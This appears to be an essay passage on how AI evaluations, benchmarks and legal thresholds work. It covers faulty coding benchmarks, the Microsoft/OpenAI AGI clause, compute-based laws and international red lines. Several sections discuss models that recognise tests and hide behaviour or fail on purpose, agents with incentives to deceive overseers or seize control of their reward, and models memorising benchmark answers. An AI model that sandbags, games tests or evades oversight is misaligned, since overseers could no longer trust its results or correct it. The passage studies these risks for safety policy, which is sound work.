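| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of software affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the standard software and reasoning set to the maximum. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

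OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported something similar for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard software. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

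Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard software is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the tools its developer made for it. A threshold for danger should use the most effective set-up testers can find, because an attacker would have no reason to use a weaker one.

Even then, someone may write better supporting software for the model after the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have concluded from the first test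 that the model was well below it.

### Faulty tasks

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. It was already a corrected version of an older benchmark, and three experts had checked each problem. OpenAI used it to track progress in programming, including for its Preparedness Framework.

By early 2026, improvement on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one case, the automatic marking required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix could still fail.

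That percentage is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The apparent slowdown may therefore have come more from the benchmark than from the models.

Other errors made models look better than they were. All the models OpenAI checked for memorised answers had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training and could reproduce details of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought were almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it knew about a later release of the software. Because faulty marking lowers scores and memorisation raises them, a score alone can't show how well a model programs.

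OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A human-supervised automated review found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

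A score of 80.3% is higher than the share of tasks that work properly, so the model must have passed some broken tasks. Some tasks were marked so loosely that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

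OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits and withdrawing its advice. But programming is one of the easiest abilities to test, because a computer can run the code. Tests that rely on experts' opinions, as many in biology do, probably contain faults that are harder to find. A company that restricts a model once it scores 80% on a test needs to know what score a perfect model would get.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

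All these problems matter more when a model fails a test than when it passes. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a fair test, it has that ability even if it fails later tests. If it doesn't break in, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at MIRI, conclude that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one.

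A simple calculation shows how little a run of failures can prove. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is no higher than about 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But at a 1% success rate, an attacker who could make 10,000 attempts would still expect about 100 successes. The result also applies only to the task and set-up that the testers used, and the model might succeed more often with better software.

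Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers will always see weaker abilities in a model before dangerous ones appear. A developer might plan to restrict a model once it can do half of the steps in an attack, but one improvement in training could enable it to do all of them before the next round of tests.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse by people. Testers only have to discover what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. A developer can give its testers advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it further for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, but not with the tests of 2024. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

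*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that policymakers treat test results as lower limits and add a conservative safety margin. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the margin. In the Naptime example, better software raised the success rate fourteenfold, from 5% to 71%, and few developers would have allowed for an error that large.

This is why developers sometimes add safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would cost $50 million in lost sales, and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $10 billion in damage. Restricting the model is then cheaper for society if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 0.5%, so waiting for proof would be a mistake. But if the company expected to pay for only a tenth of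 the damage, restricting the model would save it money only when that chance was above about 5%.

Acting on doubt can make a threshold less informative. No test can completely rule out an ability, so a developer could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model. The phrase is informative only if the developer also explains which tests it ran and what result would have reassured it. Otherwise, critics who suspect that such warnings also serve as advertising cannot check the claim.

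### Models that recognise tests

Developers also want to know what a model tends to do with its abilities. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

That could reflect a real improvement in how Astra behaves, but a model that behaved better because it recognised the test would also get 0%. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) had warned of this possibility and recommended against relying only on tests of behaviour.

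Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave if it had the opportunity, and that their test would catch such a model half of the time. If the model behaves well, they can lower their estimate to about 5%. Now suppose that such a model would recognise the test 90% of the time and hide its behaviour. The same result should then lower their estimate only to about 9.5%.

A model that recognises a test might also fail it on purpose to hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers could try to prevent this by training the model on the task, but only if people know how to do the task well enough to provide examples. If the model passes, it matters much less whether it recognised the test, because it can't break into a computer without knowing how.

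### Agents that nobody can safely test

Some safety researchers agree with Gebru and Torres that developers are building systems they can't properly test. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes this argument. Its five authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, promoted the article with its warning about "AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

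Long-term planning agents choose between plans by how well each is likely to achieve a goal over a long period. One example is an agent that developers train to maximise a reward. People can withhold the reward, so an agent that plans much better than they do has a strong incentive to deceive them or take away their control.

To find out whether the agent would do this, testers could give it a real opportunity, but then it might succeed. They could give it a fake one, but an agent capable enough to be dangerous might recognise the fake and behave well until its release. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Michael Cohen said that researchers could spend years tricking agents, and publish hundreds of papers about it, without learning anything about the first agent that sees through the trick.

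Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rules if researchers found a way to be confident that such agents were safe. The proposal still needs a threshold for "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests using proxies for capability and admits that these would also cover some harmless systems.

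His argument assumes, among other things, that the agent would consider seizing control of its own reward and could succeed. He didn't think the argument clearly applied to the language models of the time, which got most of their ability from imitating human writing and were only weak reinforcement learners. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which makes the argument more relevant to current models but doesn't show that any of them meets its assumptions.

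AI developers accept many of these limits on testing and continue to build general systems, adding safeguards and monitoring to make up for what tests might miss. Barnett and Thiergart think tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but shouldn't be the main reason for believing a system is safe.

Gebru and Torres would reject the claim that a powerful general agent is safe because it passed its tests, and so would Cohen and colleagues, but the two groups would restrict different systems. Gebru and Torres would object to a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, even one that doesn't make or carry out plans of its own, because nobody can list its uses. Cohen and colleagues' ban wouldn't cover a chatbot without plans of its own, and Bengio has since proposed building something similar. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes his "Scientist AI"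 as a system that explains the world but never acts to please people or pursue ideals.

An agent that only manages a pension fund might plan 30 years ahead far better than any person could. Its task would be well defined, so it would avoid Gebru and Torres's main objection. But if it could also escape human control, Cohen and colleagues wouldn't allow anyone to build it, because testers can know what a system is for without knowing how far it would go to achieve it.

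## What laws, international statements and contracts use as triggers

Lawmakers have mostly used triggers that appear in a company's records, such as computing power and revenue, which avoids the difficulty of testing for dangerous abilities. None of the main laws on advanced AI uses AGI as a trigger. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI did, but the companies appear to have removed that trigger in April 2026. "Super intelligence" is the general term now returning to official use, although the US government hasn't attached any legal duty to reaching it.

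### The contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the AGI clause through seven years of announcements. Under the early terms, Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* pointed out that six people would therefore decide when a disputed concept applied.

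OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests in whether AGI was declared. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI could have used a declaration to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a later agreement contained a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to a definition much like the one in OpenAI's charter.

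The profit test is less exact than it sounds, because the reported wording refers to an ability to make profits, which the companies would have had to estimate. If OpenAI's systems earned $10 billion in a year, whether they could generate $100 billion would depend on prices, competitors and how many years counted. The threshold could also change without any change in AI, since it would have risen if OpenAI had agreed to pay its early investors more.

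OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't specify what evidence the panel would use. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision that replaced the most important AGI triggers with dates.

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
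| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The companies' announcements agree on these terms. Microsoft (2025) confirms that the revenue share was to last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft also confirms the later dates. According to the April announcements, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. He is probably right, but the contract isn't public, so some lesser provision might still mention AGI.

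Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" about four months after the revision. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October terms, the panel would have reviewed the declaration, and the payments to Microsoft would have ended if the panel had confirmed it. Even a formal declaration wouldn't affect the payments under the April terms.

This history supports the ethics scholars' complaint that AGI is too vague to use. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried using a board, a sum of money and a panel of experts to decide when AGI had been reached, and then dropped the term. OpenAI said it wanted more certainty. The companies replaced AGI with a date rather than a task-based threshold. A date was enough for dividing money, but it can't be used to tell when a model has become dangerous.

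The October agreement also contained a more measurable trigger. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, limits based on computing power would apply to the resulting models. Several laws also use computing power as a trigger.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, all have triggers based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

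| Law | Training compute | Size of company | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | No minimum revenue | Its code of practice names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
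| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same as California's |

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute *C* from the number of adjustable values in a model, *N*, and the number of word fragments in its training text, *D*:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion adjustable values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold but less than half of the American one.

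Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as expert-level skill in virology. The revenue test spares universities and small companies the heaviest duties, and a court can verify revenue from company accounts. Neither number measures danger, so the laws separately describe the harms that companies must assess.

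California's description is unusually specific. To count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
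- evades the control of its developer or user.

These abilities are close to the task-based thresholds in developers' frameworks, but they don't determine when a company must add safeguards. Large developers must address the abilities on the California list in their published safety plans, which are due whether or not any model has those abilities. The state can therefore demand a plan without first proving that a model can help make a weapon.

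These laws don't mention AGI, which only modestly supports the view that the risk argument never needed the concept. Legislators can require companies to prepare for mass deaths without deciding whether a machine has general intelligence. But the laws don't establish how likely those deaths are, and they would make sense even to someone who thought such deaths very unlikely.

Compute also becomes a worse measure of ability over time. As training methods improve, a new model can fall below the American threshold and be at least as capable as earlier models above it. The thresholds don't account for later improvements in the software around a model.

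The European law has ways to correct some of these errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't present systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

### Where generality survives

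The European and Californian compute thresholds apply only to models that are general. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53 covers models trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks.

The European Commission's guidelines show how officials might apply such a phrase. They suggest treating 10²³ operations of compute, together with the ability to generate language, images from text or video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They would exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if its developer used ten times that much compute. This standard is far less demanding than AGI, because a chatbot can be general-purpose even if it performs badly at the tasks it covers, such as writing poems, summarising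 contracts and answering questions about plumbing.

The requirement for generality can also exclude a dangerous specialized model. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model only on genetic sequences, and the model turns out to be very good at designing viruses. The company could argue that SB 53 doesn't apply, because it trained the model on narrow data for a narrow purpose.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for one kind of specialized model, those trained mainly on biological sequences.

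Another part of the EU law comes closer to using a single scale of intelligence. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. If one model leads in biology and another in programming, the law doesn't specify which is more advanced. The compute presumption avoids this question, but it works as a filter only because models trained with more compute tend to be better at many things. People who want to keep a general concept can fairly cite this dependence, but it doesn't show that lawmakers have endorsed AGI.

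The EU AI Act also contains triggers based on use, which are much closer to what Gebru and Torres asked for. It will place extra duties on AI used for purposes such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A simple program that ranks applicants unfairly can fall within those rules even if no test would find it to have dangerous abilities. The rules also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a system that decides who gets a job has power over people even if its other abilities are limited.

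### Red lines

International statements have tended to name abilities, actions or uses directly. In May 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU said severe risks might come from AI that could give meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The governments left the thresholds for later work.

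Two months earlier, scientists including Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao had met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines". They said that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
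- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These scientists described the dangers they feared without mentioning "AGI", so their statement is better evidence than the laws are that the argument about AI risk doesn't need the term. The five lines require different kinds of evidence that a system has crossed them. The line about cyberattacks covers what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross it with a locked-down model that had never attacked anyone. A system with every skill needed to gain power could avoid crossing the line about power by not using those skills, because that line covers what a system actually does.

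Astra's "critical" rating suggests that AI has already reached the Beijing statement's cyber line, or is very near it. OpenAI restricted the model under its own policy, but the statement gives nobody the authority to require such a restriction.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It tried to supply the missing enforcement by urging governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested banning, among other things, giving AI control of nuclear weapons, letting it impersonate people, and releasing systems that could copy themselves without human approval. A government could enforce the nuclear rule without measuring any model's ability, because it already decides who can launch its weapons.

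### The return of "superintelligence"

A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

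Bengio signed both this statement and the Beijing one, so the choice of words may depend on the purpose. Engineers can use a list to see what to look for, while the signatories can use "superintelligence" to describe to the public the kind of future they want to prevent. The statement could win support without a test for superintelligence, but a law based on it would need one, and would also have to specify how many scientists make a broad consensus.

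The US government has adopted the same word for nearly the opposite reason. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", on the grounds that the new term better captures the technology's promise. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative opinion of AI.

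For now, the order gives "super intelligence" the same legal meaning as "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the clause, which refers to an existing federal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. An email filter that predicts which messages are junk would probably qualify, and federal officials would then have to call it super intelligence.

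This is a good reason not to treat official vocabulary as evidence about AI. The order doesn't show that superintelligence has arrived or that intelligence is a single quantity. The absence of "AGI" from a statute also doesn't prove that the concept is meaningless, since legislators may avoid a sound concept because it would be too hard to prove in court that a system meets it.

The order could still affect the law later. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact it. A narrower or broader definition could change which products fall under laws that now cover AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* adds that federal terms might differ from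 those in state laws and industry standards.

In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost analysis, and that companies might challenge it as compelled speech. Such a rule would govern what companies write about their technology but would not limit what they build.

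On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The leaders committed their companies to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

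The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that enter systems without authorization, most of which developers' frameworks already name. Despite the accord's title, nothing in it depends on whether a model is superintelligent. It also doesn't define how much ability in any of these areas is too much, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of quite different strictness.

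*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) treats the accord as voluntary, but it might still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or investors could take action against a company that breaks a public promise. Courts might also come to regard the four layers as what a reasonably careful developer does. The accord suggests that legislators might eventually make them law.

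Four days before the accord, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can exchange information about accidents without agreeing on what to call the dialogue, but a treaty that limited "super intelligence" would require them to agree on a definition of it.

### How to write a ban

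Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, objects in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Naming the disaster may be the easiest way to define a forbidden technology, but a law has to work before the harm occurs, and nobody could enforce it after extinction.

A ban on AI that could cause extinction would need a maximum acceptable probability, and experts disagree enormously about how likely any system is to cause it. Without a maximum, a ban on "driving that could kill someone" would cover every journey. A supporter of the AI ban could reply that the word "could" makes it a rule about risk, and that laws often punish people for taking risks. For example, driving over the alcohol limit is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. But police can enforce that law because it names an amount of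 alcohol they can measure.

Hernandez therefore wants precise thresholds for dangerous steps that come before the disaster, and strict liability, under which a company is responsible for crossing a threshold whatever it intended. Her model is nuclear treaties, which restrict concrete things. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, treats eight kilograms of plutonium, which its inspectors can weigh, as roughly the amount with which someone might make a bomb.

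*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a 2024 forum post, asks whether a vague definition would make a ban unworkable. Many laws depend on vague words. The main US competition statute, from 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and judges have spent more than a century working out what that means. Hernandez replies that courts can tolerate ambiguity about ordinary crimes because a wrong decision doesn't end civilisation. Judges also refine vague rules by deciding many cases, and they might see very few about superintelligence before a very important one.

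Companies can comply with the wording of a precise rule and still defeat its purpose. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited rifles with certain combinations of features, so manufacturers removed some of the features and sold very similar rifles. Similarly, a developer facing a limit of 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and put its remaining effort into better training data.

SB 53 partly solves the drafting problem by using both approaches. Compute and revenue determine which companies have the heaviest duties, and the description of deaths and damage defines what those companies must plan for. This is easier in a law about planning than in a ban, because if SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. A ban with the same error may deprive people of something useful, and a ban that misses a dangerous model may fail completely.

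A ban on superintelligence would also need a compute limit that falls over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep out the same abilities. Meta used slightly more than that in 2024 to train Llama 3.1, which anybody can already download, so the limit would by then apply to new models trained with no more compute than Llama 3.1.
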